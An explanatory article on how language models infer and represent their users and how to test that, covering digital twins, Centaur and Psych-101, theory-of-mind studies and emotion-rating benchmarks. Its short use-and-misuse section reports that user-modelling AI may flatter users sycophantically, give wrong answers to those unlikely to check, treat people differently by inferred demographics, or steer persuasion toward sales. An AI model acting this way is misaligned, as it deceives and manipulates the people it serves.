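# How Well Language Models Model Their Users, and How to Test It

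## What it means for a language model to model its user

A language model is a program trained to continue text, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models further trained to answer people. Their answers vary with the person who asks. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user mentions the Eiffel Tower, then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar, and the model answers in euros without being told that the user lives in France. A system's *user model* is whatever it represents about the person it is serving, whether written down or implicit in its computations. *Personalisation* is adapting a response to information about the particular user.

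The idea is older than language models. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) opens with a stranger asking a librarian for books on China. The right books depend on whether the stranger is a child who has just seen a television programme, a student with a term paper or a scholar of Eastern thought. Rich's program, Grundy, recommended novels. It asked users for their name and a few words describing themselves, then filled the gaps from stereotypes. It guessed from the name John that one user was a man, and from this that he had a fairly high tolerance for violence and little interest in romance. Grundy recorded a confidence rating and a reason for each guess. Without the ratings, the guesses would be *over-inference*, which means treating something about the user as known when the user never communicated it.

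Grundy's record of John was an *explicit profile*, a user model stored as readable text or data. The saved memories of present-day assistants are explicit profiles too. A *latent user model* exists only in the language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a conversation, so users can't read it directly. It can also be wrong, since the user who mentioned the Eiffel Tower may be a Texan planning a holiday. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines its object of study as who the model takes the user to be, which may differ from who the user is. One sign of a latent user model is the language model's *revealed belief*, the assumptions about the user that show in its answers to follow-up questions.

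Reading the explicit user profile isn't enough to determine what information an assistant used for a given answer. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes assistants that select and transform their stored information for each request, so the information they use may not match any saved record.

### A state that changes during the conversation

Some of what a user model may contain, such as age or politics, lasts for years, while what the user knows, wants or feels now lasts for minutes. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) separates the two in its *user simulator*, a language model that plays the user so that an assistant can be tested without people. The simulated user has a stable state, with long-term goals, beliefs and values, and a dynamic state, with short-term intent, emotion and any tension between competing wants. If an assistant saves a user's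 profession, that record will usually still be right next month, but a record that she is upset may be wrong by the evening. *STALE* (2026), which concerns assistants whose memories are out of date, treats the user's state as something that keeps changing and that a system must infer from incomplete and noisy messages.

*Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who writes, "I've been taking the new medication for two weeks." She may be anxious about side effects, calmly tracking her progress, or thinking about giving up the drug, and each possibility calls for a different reply. Suppose the assistant gives this user, Anna, a list of common side effects, and she then asks whether it is normal to be this tired. She is wondering whether to stop taking the drug but hasn't said so.

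Luo and colleagues write the situation down like this:

$$p(o_t, s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\; p(o_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is Anna's state at turn $t$, $a_{t-1}$ is the assistant's previous action, and $o_t$ is the message the assistant now observes. The first factor on the right, the transition model, gives the probability of each new state given her old state and the assistant's last action. For example, a list of side effects can make a calm person worry. The second factor, the observation model, gives the probability that a person in that state writes this message. The assistant sees the messages and its own actions, but not the state.

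Inferring the user's state from the message requires Bayes' rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant starts with a 20% probability that Anna is worried, and the transition model predicts that the assistant's list raises this to 30%. A worried person would send the question about tiredness with probability 0.6, and a settled person with probability 0.2. The probability that she is worried and sends the message is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the probability that she is settled and sends it is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Given the message, the probability that she is worried is therefore 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14), or about 56%. The rise from 20% to 30% comes from the predicted effect of the assistant's list, and the rise from 30% to 56% comes from her message.

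Researchers define the hidden state differently. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) defines it as the task the user wants done and the constraints revealed so far. The equation describes the problem an assistant faces, so it would hold even for an assistant that ignored Anna completely. Luo and colleagues designed a system to track the state, but whether anything inside an ordinary assistant corresponds to $s_t$ is an empirical question.

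### Four claims of rising strength

When someone says that a model "understands its users", they may mean any of these:

1. The model predicts people in general.
2. The model predicts this person.
3. The model's answers depend on a representation of this person.
4. The model uses that representation to change this person's mind.

Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the next. A later claim can also be true when an earlier one is false, because a model's answers can depend on a badly wrong picture of Anna.

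A language model can make predictions about people in general. For example, it might predict that people who ask about tiredness two weeks into a new drug are often worried, and that some of them will stop taking it. To check this, researchers would ask many such people and compare their answers with the model's predictions. One reference point needed to interpret the resulting score is the *chance baseline*, the score from guessing without any information. It can be surprisingly high. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) scored predictions by closeness, so a guess of 6 scored 0.833 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale. Random answers scored 0.629 on that measure.

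The *noise ceiling* is the best score any predictor could reach, given how inconsistent people's answers are. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) estimates one for models that predict how alike people find pairs of faces. The models made the same prediction for every participant, but participants disagreed, so even an ideal model could not match them all. The study therefore predicted each participant's judgements from the group average. Including that participant in the average gave an upper bound on the ceiling, and leaving them out gave a lower bound.

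For the claim about this person, the ceiling is how often Anna agrees with herself when she answers the same question twice. Much of the evidence comes from "digital twins", language models given a person's earlier answers and asked to respond as that person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that its twins were 71.7% accurate, about 87.7% of the participants' own test-retest benchmark, which puts the ceiling near 82%. The ratio looks high partly because it is measured from zero rather than from chance. If random answers also scored 63% on those questions, the twins would have covered a little under half of the distance from chance to the ceiling.

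The baseline must also be higher, so that a prediction about Anna has to beat whatever the model would have predicted for anyone. Peng and colleagues tested this in 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, varying how much information the model received about each person. The correlation in the last column measures whether people who gave higher answers than others also had twins that gave higher answers than other twins.

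| What the model received about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The model achieved nearly all of its above-chance accuracy without any information about the individual. Personal data did improve the correlation, so the twins had picked up a little about each person. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when they gave GPT-4 and three open models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as the person who wrote the posts. The models' answers were not consistently better with the posts than without them. The models also did better on people near the middle of each trait, for whom a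 guess close to the average is nearly right anyway.

The claim about representation concerns the model's internals. The assistant's reply to Anna may have changed because something in its activations now represents a worried patient, or because the word "tired" triggered a stock paragraph on fatigue. Researchers can look for such a representation with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as the user's assumed age, from a model's activations. In a talk, Viegas (2024) questioned whether a probe that outputs "wealthy" after the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" has detected an attribute of the user or only of the words.

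*Steering* gets closer to an answer by changing a model's activations while it runs and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Holmov and colleagues steered the open model Llama-3.1-8B towards a different picture of the user, which flipped 78% of its answers to questions about the targeted attribute. A random change of the same size flipped 13%. The edit was imprecise, also flipping 37% of answers about the other attributes, but the model's picture of the user plainly affected what it wrote.

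The strongest claim is that the assistant works out why Anna might stop, for instance because she believes that the tiredness is permanent, and chooses the sentence that will change this belief. Testing this claim requires evidence from Anna herself, gathered in a *randomised controlled trial*, an experiment that assigns people to conditions by chance so that differences in outcome can be attributed to the condition. The trial also has to vary what the assistant can learn about the person it is talking to, because a good general argument can change many minds too. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for this precaution: OpenAI's o3 persuaded people although it had failed a stricter task that required it to find out what its target knew and valued.

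### Prediction and causal understanding

*Theory of mind* is the ability to understand behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and other mental states. Psychologists have mostly tested it by asking for predictions, but *Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) explains why a correct prediction doesn't show how someone reached it. For example, Harold wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck that he saw in the north lot this morning, but it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace correctly predicts that he will go north. She may have used causal understanding, reasoning that what he saw caused a belief about where the truck is, and that this belief and his hunger will cause him to walk there. Or she may have made an associative prediction, having noticed only that Harold always goes to the last place he saw the truck.

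They differ once Grace wants Harold to find the truck. Suppose he uses the south door only on days when the truck is in the south lot. The door is then an excellent predictor of where he will go, but sending him through it won't help, because he will walk out and turn north. Telling him to look out of the south window works, because it changes his belief. Moore and colleagues call this *planning theory of mind*, which means using an understanding of someone's mental states to plan how to change them, in live interaction. The strongest of the four claims is that a model does this. Success at influencing people doesn't prove that claim either, as Ho and colleagues point out, since a person can learn by habit which phrases make Harold smile without modeling his mind.

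Much of the disagreement over whether language models "have" theory of mind comes from this ambiguity. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish matching people's answers from matching the computation that produces those answers. They illustrate the difference with a robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it senses a red dot, which passes the mirror test for self-recognition without recognising itself.

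One way to tell the two apart is to change the surface of a problem but keep its logic. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers asked it which of two containers of fruit a character would open, the near one or the one across the room, for every combination of beliefs, desires and contents. Then they replaced distance with waiting time and fruit with film genres, so that every case had an exact counterpart. In both versions, a human-like model fitted GPT-4o's answers better than any of the simpler rules the researchers tried. But GPT-4o's predictions in the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, whereas a single causal model should give nearly the same pattern in both. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results provide little evidence about current models, but the same method can be used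 to test them.

Another way is to examine the model's internal computations. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) tested mainly the open model Qwen2.5-14B on stories in which an object moves while a character isn't looking. They swapped the outputs of individual attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, and measured how the answer changed. Largely the same heads mattered whether the story involved a character's outdated belief or an outdated photograph, and also when a copied variable in Python code kept its old value. A signal taken from the photograph stories changed the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than the signal from the belief stories did.

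This doesn't rule out other mechanisms specific to minds, and a general detector of outdated information could well be one part of a causal model. But the language model can answer the belief question correctly using a mechanism that also works for photographs, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it understands anything about Anna.

### Use and misuse

If the assistant modelled Anna more accurately, it could notice that she is close to stopping and ask her about it. But it could also use what it infers about her in ways that harm her. Choi and colleagues list three harms that can result from modelling users. A model that tracks what users know may give wrong answers to those unlikely to check. One that infers their opinions may show *sycophancy*, agreeing with or affirming the user at the expense of accuracy or honest judgement. And a model that guesses demographic traits from writing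 style may treat people differently without good reason. These inferences can also affect safety, since Holmov and colleagues found that whether a model refuses a harmful request depends partly on the intent it infers in the user.

The system that Luo and colleagues built picks the reply predicted to reduce its uncertainty about the user and move the conversation towards a preferred outcome. In their counselling setting, the designers want that outcome to be good for the patient, but the same formula would work equally well if the outcome were a sale. Choi and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb for telling these cases apart, that personalisation is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. Anna can't apply that rule to a latent user model because she can't see it.

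## Testing whether a model predicts how people reason and choose

The claim that a model predicts people in general is the easiest of the four to test, because psychologists have recorded millions of choices in experiments. The tester picks experiments with a record of every response, describes in words what each participant saw, and has the model predict what the participant did next.

Some of the data must stay out of the model's training. Holding out participants tests whether the model can predict new people doing a familiar task, while holding out whole tasks tests whether it can predict people in a situation it has no examples of. The second test matters more for an assistant, because nobody has run an experiment on patients in exactly Anna's position.

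The model should give a probability for every possible response, since a single guess hides how sure it was. The usual score is the average negative log-likelihood:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded responses and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the person's actual response. A lower score is better. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, 0.5 adds 0.69, and 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes raise the score much more.

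On this scale, random guessing between two options scores 0.69. A base-rate guess gives each option the share of people who usually choose it, which requires counting choices but no psychology. A cognitive model is harder to beat. It is a set of equations that psychologists wrote for one kind of task, such as choosing between gambles. The noise ceiling limits how well any of these methods can score. If someone who faces the same choice repeatedly takes the first option 80% of the time, a model that assigns that option a probability of exactly 80% still scores 0.50.

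### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) followed this procedure on a large scale in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They rewrote 160 psychological experiments as text by hand to make Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. Each text covers one participant's whole session. The experiments include memory tests, tasks where people learn to sort objects into categories, and "bandit" tasks, where people repeatedly choose between options whose payoffs they have to discover.

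The researchers then created a model called Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on new data, which here came from 90% of the participants in each experiment. The researchers kept the other 10% for testing. They left the original parameters unchanged and adjusted a small added set, equal in number to 0.15% of the originals. Training counted only errors in predicting the human responses, so the model learned to predict what people do rather than how experimenters phrase instructions.

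| What was new in the test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The story around a familiar task | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The whole domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur predicted new participants' responses better than the specialised cognitive models in all but one experiment. Its score of 0.44 means that it gave a typical probability of 64% to the response the person made, compared with 57% for the cognitive models and 56% for ordinary Llama. The advantage is consistent but small, at about a fifth of the standard deviation across responses.

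The other rows show how well this result holds for tasks that differ from those in training. Psych-101 contains a game in which people send spaceships to planets in search of treasure, and Centaur also predicted the choices of people who played the same game with magic carpets. It predicted choices reasonably well in a three-option bandit task too, although none of the bandit tasks in its training had exactly three options. The cognitive model scored 0.98 on that task, not much better than the 1.10 for random guessing, because its settings came from a two-option task. Ordinary Llama is therefore the more informative comparison in that row.

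Logical reasoning is the hardest case, since the researchers had kept all such experiments out of Psych-101. Fine-tuning on other experiments raised the typical probability given to the actual response from 15% for Llama to 19% for Centaur, but the predictions were still poor.

In all these tests, Centaur's input included the participant's actual choices up to that point. Binz and colleagues also ran it on its own, feeding its own choices back to it. In one bandit task, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. In the treasure game, some of its simulated players planned ahead, some repeated whichever choice had just earned a reward, and some mixed the two, much as real players do.

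A language model may have read about a famous experiment during its original training and could then recall the result instead of predicting it. The preprint *Centaur* (2024) reports a check for this. Memorised text becomes suspiciously easy for a model to continue after the first few words, and the researchers found no such pattern in any of the experiments. But they checked each text only up to the first human choice, so the check can detect a memorised task description but can't show whether Llama had read elsewhere how people usually behave in that task.

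Psych-101 also provides little evidence for or against the claim about a particular person. Binz and colleagues still want to add information about individual differences, such as age, personality and income. Centaur can pick up a participant's habits from earlier choices in the same session, but Psych-101 doesn't track participants from one experiment to another, so nobody can use it to test whether those habits help predict what the same person does in a different task.

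### Prediction without explanation

The main criticism of Centaur is that it predicts behaviour without explaining it. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that a theory of the mind has to rule some things out. No serious theory of memory, for example, allows memories to become easier to recall simply because time has passed. But a language model fine-tuned on invented data showing that pattern would probably learn it as readily as it learns the pattern in real data. Its success on real data therefore shows that the behaviour is regular, but not what makes it regular.

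Orr and colleagues also object that Centaur received a written version of each experiment, while many of the participants had looked at pictures or responded under time pressure. Nobody gave the written versions to people. Without that comparison, a tester can't tell how much of a model's error comes from modeling people poorly and how much from being given a different task. This practical objection applies to any test of this kind.

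*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that had no training on the treasure game but could look up a description of how it works. Some of them fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. Binz and colleagues had also reported that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans of people playing the game better than Llama's did, but Da Pelo and colleagues obtained high agreement with brain scans from models without the special training. If quite different systems reach the same score, the score can't show that one of them works the way people do. The paper calls the mistake of drawing that conclusion from a score the "ascription fallacy".

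Binz and colleagues had already weakened their claims somewhat. Orr and colleagues note that the preprint presented Centaur as the first unified model of human cognition, while the published paper uses that phrase only in its conclusion and makes no strong claim with it. The published paper describes turning Centaur into a theory as the next step.

It also gives an example of how a model that predicts choices without explaining them can help researchers find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. It proposed that people take the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the best expert. On a measure that penalises both poor fit and complexity, where lower is better, this rule, written as equations, scored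 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed, and found that people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised rule that weighed both considerations was still readable and scored 71.7.

That is one small dataset, with fewer than 100 participants, and the researchers did the interpreting. Still, it is a fair answer to the objection that prediction doesn't advance understanding. How much the missing mechanism matters for an assistant depends on the task. An assistant can estimate the chance that Anna will stop taking her medicine without knowing the mechanism behind her choice, but it needs to know that mechanism to decide what to tell her.

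### Shortcuts, and much smaller models

Another suspicion is that Centaur barely uses the description of each experiment. People repeat themselves, so a model could do well by continuing the pattern in someone's earlier choices. In 2025, two groups of critics reported that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when they deleted the task instructions, or everything except past choices. Each group tested only four experiments.

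Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, repeated the test on 27, using eight smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101 themselves. They measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing remained after they had removed part of the text:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{reduced}}}{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of options, and random guessing scores $\ln k$. If guessing scores 0.69, the full text 0.45 and the reduced text 0.57, then $R$ is 0.12 / 0.24 = 0.5, so the reduced text keeps half of the full text's advantage over guessing.

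Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage, which is consistent with the critics' view. Oh and Gobet then also replaced the details of what participants had seen and been told with placeholders such as "a shape" or "some points", keeping the layout of each trial. $R$ fell to −0.12, slightly worse than guessing. With past choices alone, it was −0.26. The models had evidently relied on the content of the experiments.

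The placeholders may explain the negative values, since text full of them is unlike anything in the training data, and a model given such unfamiliar text can easily do worse than guessing. A model trained only on past choices might predict better from them. Still, the result rules out the simple version of the criticism, that these models get their accuracy from past choices and ignore the rest.

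Oh and Gobet's other finding is more useful to someone judging a product. Model size barely mattered for new participants in familiar experiments, but larger models did clearly better on experiments from outside Psych-101. They trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. On the familiar experiments, the eight main models all scored between 0.51 and 0.54. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Centaur's size, matched their reproduction of Centaur once they allowed fine-tuning to change it enough. On eighteen experiments from outside Psych-101, the same models ranged from 0.79 to 1.03.

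On familiar experiments, all fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3. On the new experiments, only three did. The comparison is uneven because most of the fourteen are smaller than that model. Even so, scores on tasks unlike those in training are a more useful guide, since anyone who chose a small "model of human behaviour" for its Psych-101 score might have been better off with an ordinary language model.

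Models of very different sizes reach nearly the same score on Psych-101, so Oh and Gobet suggest using small ones to estimate the noise ceiling for these experiments. What no model can predict may be inconsistency in people, but they acknowledge that it may also be structure that this kind of training misses. The estimate is therefore safer as a minimum for what is predictable than as a maximum.

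### Predicting the results of experiments

Centaur predicts one choice at a time. Social scientists often want to know instead whether a message or policy changes people's answers on average, and a model can forecast this without special training. For *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples in the United States, with 119,330 participants and 469 experimental effects. They described imaginary Americans to GPT-4, showed it what the participants had seen, and had it answer as each imaginary American would. They took the difference between the average simulated answers in two conditions as the predicted effect.

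The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier working paper from the same project, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of effects. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended, so recall can't account for it. On 15 "megastudies", which test many interventions at once, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

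An earlier paper, *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), reported similar evidence. It tested how well models could forecast the findings of one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

A high correlation shows that the model ranks effects well, but not that it predicts their size accurately. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is double the true effect. GPT-4's predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones, according to the economist Steve Bickley, who wrote about the study when it was published. He also reports that averaging the model's predictions with human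 forecasts gave better results than either alone, and that accuracy was somewhat higher for white and Republican samples. He suggests using such forecasts to decide which experiments are worth running. Someone could also use them to pick the most damaging of a set of anti-vaccine posts, even if the model refuses to write one.

Success at this task is very weak evidence that a model understands individuals, because differences between people cancel out in an average. Suppose a leaflet raises the share of patients who keep taking a drug from 70% to 75%. A model could predict that increase exactly without being able to identify any of the patients who kept taking the drug because of the leaflet.

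An assistant would need to know something closer to an interaction, an effect that depends on the person or the circumstances. For example, a reassuring message might help anxious patients but annoy calm ones. *The AI interviewer* cites a project that reran 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a test on 319 field experiments in which GPT-4 picked the right outcome about 78% of the time, but did worse on studies of gender and on those outside Western countries.

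### Do models expect people to be too rational?

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really Are*, compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and other models of the time with a large record of people's choices between gambles. The predictions were closer to expected value theory, the rule of taking whichever gamble pays more on average, than to people's actual choices. A model with this bias would predict that someone prefers a 50% chance of $100 to a certain $45, although many people would take the $45.

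Liu and colleagues found that people make a similar mistake about one another. When people infer what someone wants from what that person chose, they tend to assume the choice was sensible. The models' inferences from other people's choices agreed closely with those of human participants, so the models had apparently learned how people think others decide.

The bias also appeared in later models. Peng and colleagues, whose digital twins mainly used GPT-4.1 from April 2025, found that the twins' answers reflected factual knowledge their human counterparts lacked and better quantitative intuition. The twins also didn't show the attraction effect, in which adding a plainly worse option makes a similar but better one more appealing, or the compromise effect, in which people tend to choose the middle option.

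People tend to stay with whatever option is already selected, which is called the default effect. The twins showed this effect strongly in a classic published experiment, probably because the result was in GPT-4.1's training data, but they didn't show it in a new experiment. A tester who used only textbook experiments would have concluded that the model reproduces human biases. Testers can avoid this mistake by writing new experiments.

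Greater capability alone doesn't seem to fix the problem. Peng and colleagues also built twins from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 gave the best overall results. Oh and Gobet cite a 2026 study by Binz and others, which found that post-training made models less like people across model families and sizes. This is a problem because the models people talk to have all been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

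These results don't show what the newest assistants do. An easy check is to give the assistant choices in which people reliably depart from the sensible option, in a newly written setting, and ask it what percentage of people will choose each option. In Anna's case, the error would be to assume that she will weigh up the benefits and carry on with the medicine once she has read that the tiredness usually passes.

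### From groups to individuals

Suppose 60% of people answer yes to each of ten yes-or-no survey questions, and a model always predicts a 60% chance of yes. This forecasts the group perfectly. But to predict one person's answers, the model can only guess yes to every question, and it will be right 60% of the time on average. If answers to the ten questions are unrelated, it will get the whole survey right for about six people in a thousand. Its negative log-likelihood is 0.67 per question, barely better than the 0.69 of a coin toss.

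Now suppose that people give the same answer 90% of the time when they retake the survey a month later. Anyone who had Anna's earlier answers could predict about 90% of her new ones. The 30 points between 60% and 90% represent what can be learned about individuals in this example, and the perfect group forecast contains none of that information.

A model that matches more individual answers can be worse at reproducing the survey total. Suppose 60% of people would answer yes to a question. If the model predicts yes for everyone, 60% of its predictions are correct, but its simulated survey shows everyone agreeing. If it predicts yes at random 60% of the time, the survey total comes out right, but only 52% of its predictions are correct (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, found the first kind of distortion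 in real simulated surveys. Synthetic respondents tended to make some answers look almost universal, and they also tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups.

Testers who report accuracy should therefore state which kind they mean. They should also state how they calculated any correlation, since it can be calculated across questions for each person or across people for each question. Suppose the share of people who say yes ranges from 10% on one question to 90% on another. A model given only these shares will predict fairly well which questions Anna says yes to, so its answers will correlate with hers across the questions. But it can't predict whether she says yes more often than her neighbour. Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across people, one question at a time. They point out that an earlier study of digital twins, based on two-hour interviews, reported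 a much higher correlation than theirs but calculated it across questions for each person.

### What digital twins get wrong

Adding the full data to the demographics raised the correlation between the twins' answers and people's, but hardly changed the twins' accuracy. To explain how this can happen, Peng and colleagues give the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. With demographics alone, the model answers 3 for both. With the full data, it might answer 3 and 5. Each answer is still off by one point, but the two people are now in the right order. Twins like these might help find the patients most likely to stop taking a drug, but they would be much less useful for estimating how likely a particular patient is to stop.

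To find out what limited the twins' performance, the researchers measured the average distance between sets of answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The twins' answers were 0.252 away from those of the people they were meant to copy, but 0.175 away from those of the same model with no personal information and 0.132 away from those of twins built on demographics. Most of the information the model received about each person made little difference to its answers. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

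Even the twins' average answer to a typical question was 0.35 standard deviations from the human average, about as close as a survey of ten people would get. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so an overall accuracy figure can hide which groups they predict poorly.

Changing the technology helped little, with the best set-up, GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers turned off, raising the correlation to 0.23. Peng and colleagues also built twins on Centaur, which did worse than GPT-4.1. They suggest that Centaur's older base model or an unfamiliar format may explain this. Either way, training on the choices of thousands of people didn't make the model better at telling people apart.

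The kind of personal information may matter more. A revised version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) applies Peng and colleagues' checks to simulations based on richer accounts that people gave of themselves. These simulations agreed with the participants 70–73% of the time. They agreed more with the participants than with the base model, whereas the twins agreed more with the base model. Simulations based on a persona description relied on demographic stereotypes, as the twins had.

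### Current beliefs and new situations

The twin study doesn't quite test whether who people are or what they have said before is the better guide to their beliefs, because most of its 500 questions concerned personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences, and few bore on the opinions the model had to predict. HugAgent, a test by researchers at MIT and elsewhere that Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026) describes, comes closer. The researchers interviewed 54 people and had models predict their answers on universal healthcare, public surveillance and denser housing, using 1,742 test items.

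When the questions put a person in a new hypothetical situation, GPT-4o predicted the answers correctly 39.8% of the time without the interview and 63.1% with it. Participants who were asked again two weeks later gave the same answers 85.7% of the time. The interview closed about half of the gap between GPT-4o's accuracy without it and that ceiling. So what people have said can improve a prediction a lot, provided that it bears on the question.

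More interview rounds don't always help. As the number of rounds grew, the accuracy of the open model Qwen2.5-32B in new situations fell from 61.8% to 59.0%. With only 54 participants, a change of that size may be chance, but there is no sign of steady improvement.

Models predicted people's current beliefs better than their responses to new situations. The best result was 77.6% for current beliefs and 68.6%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, for new situations. A detailed record of someone's opinions helps with the first task, but the second also requires some idea of how the person weighs competing considerations. An assistant that can repeat what Anna thinks about her medicine may still be unable to predict how she would respond to something new.

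On the healthcare questions, the researchers separated predicting whether the new situation would change the person's position from predicting the direction of the change. When GPT-4o judged that a position would change, it got the direction right 88.9% of the time, but it was right 49.4% of the time about whether the position would change at all. A bad side effect will obviously push Anna towards stopping, but how bad it has to be before she stops is particular to her and may never come up in an interview.

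The natural thing for an assistant to predict is the user's next message. Neither HugAgent nor the twin study tests this, because both score answers to questions that researchers chose. A suitable test would hide Anna's next message in a real conversation and have the model pick it out from messages that other people sent at a similar point. The model would do this once after reading Anna's past conversations and once after reading a stranger's. If it does equally well both times, it has learned how patients talk but nothing specific to Anna.

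## Testing whether a model predicts how people will feel

Anna's decision about her medicine depends partly on how she feels about the tiredness and how she expects to feel if it continues. People who claim that a model "understands emotions" may be relying on results from any of four quite different tasks, and a good score on one is weak evidence that the model will do well on the others.

| Task | How testers score it | Human data it needs |
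|---|---|---|
| Rating the emotional tone of words and pictures | Agreement with people's average ratings | Ratings of the same items by many people |
| Answering an emotional intelligence test | Share of answers that match the key | An answer key, and scores from people who took the test |
| Forecasting how a person will feel about an event | Distance between the forecast and the person's later report | That person's report after the event |
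| Responding well to a feeling | How often judges prefer the reply to an alternative | Judges, ideally including the person who received the reply |

A tester can run the rating task and the emotional intelligence tests without involving Anna. Testing a forecast of her feelings requires asking her afterwards how she felt, and she is also the best judge of whether a reply helped.

### Rating words and pictures

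Psychologists have large collections of words and pictures that many people have rated. Two common scales are valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to excited. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and four smaller models the same items and much the same instructions as the original participants. They ran each model twenty times and averaged its ratings.

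GPT-4o's average ratings of a standard set of English words correlated with people's at 0.90 for valence and 0.79 for arousal. For happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust, the correlations ranged from 0.89 to 0.93. But the model's twenty runs differed from one another less than people did, even though the model was told to use the whole scale. The high correlations are therefore evidence only that the model can predict how people in general rate words.

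### Why correlation isn't enough

Ogg and colleagues report how well the models' ratings correlated with people's, but not how far apart the ratings were. A high correlation can hide a constant error, just as it hid the doubled effects in GPT-4's forecasts of experiments. Suppose people rate the distress in four patients' messages at 2, 3, 5 and 6 on a nine-point scale, and a model rates them at 4, 5, 7 and 8. Every rating is two points too high. The correlation is

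$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

where $x_i$ are people's ratings, $y_i$ are the model's, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages, here 4 and 6. Subtracting the averages leaves −2, −1, 1 and 2 in both cases, so the two-point error disappears from the calculation. The top and bottom of the fraction are both 10, and the correlation is a perfect 1. Yet if an assistant suggested a call to a nurse whenever it rated distress at 7 or more, it would suggest one to two of these patients, while people's ratings would lead to none.

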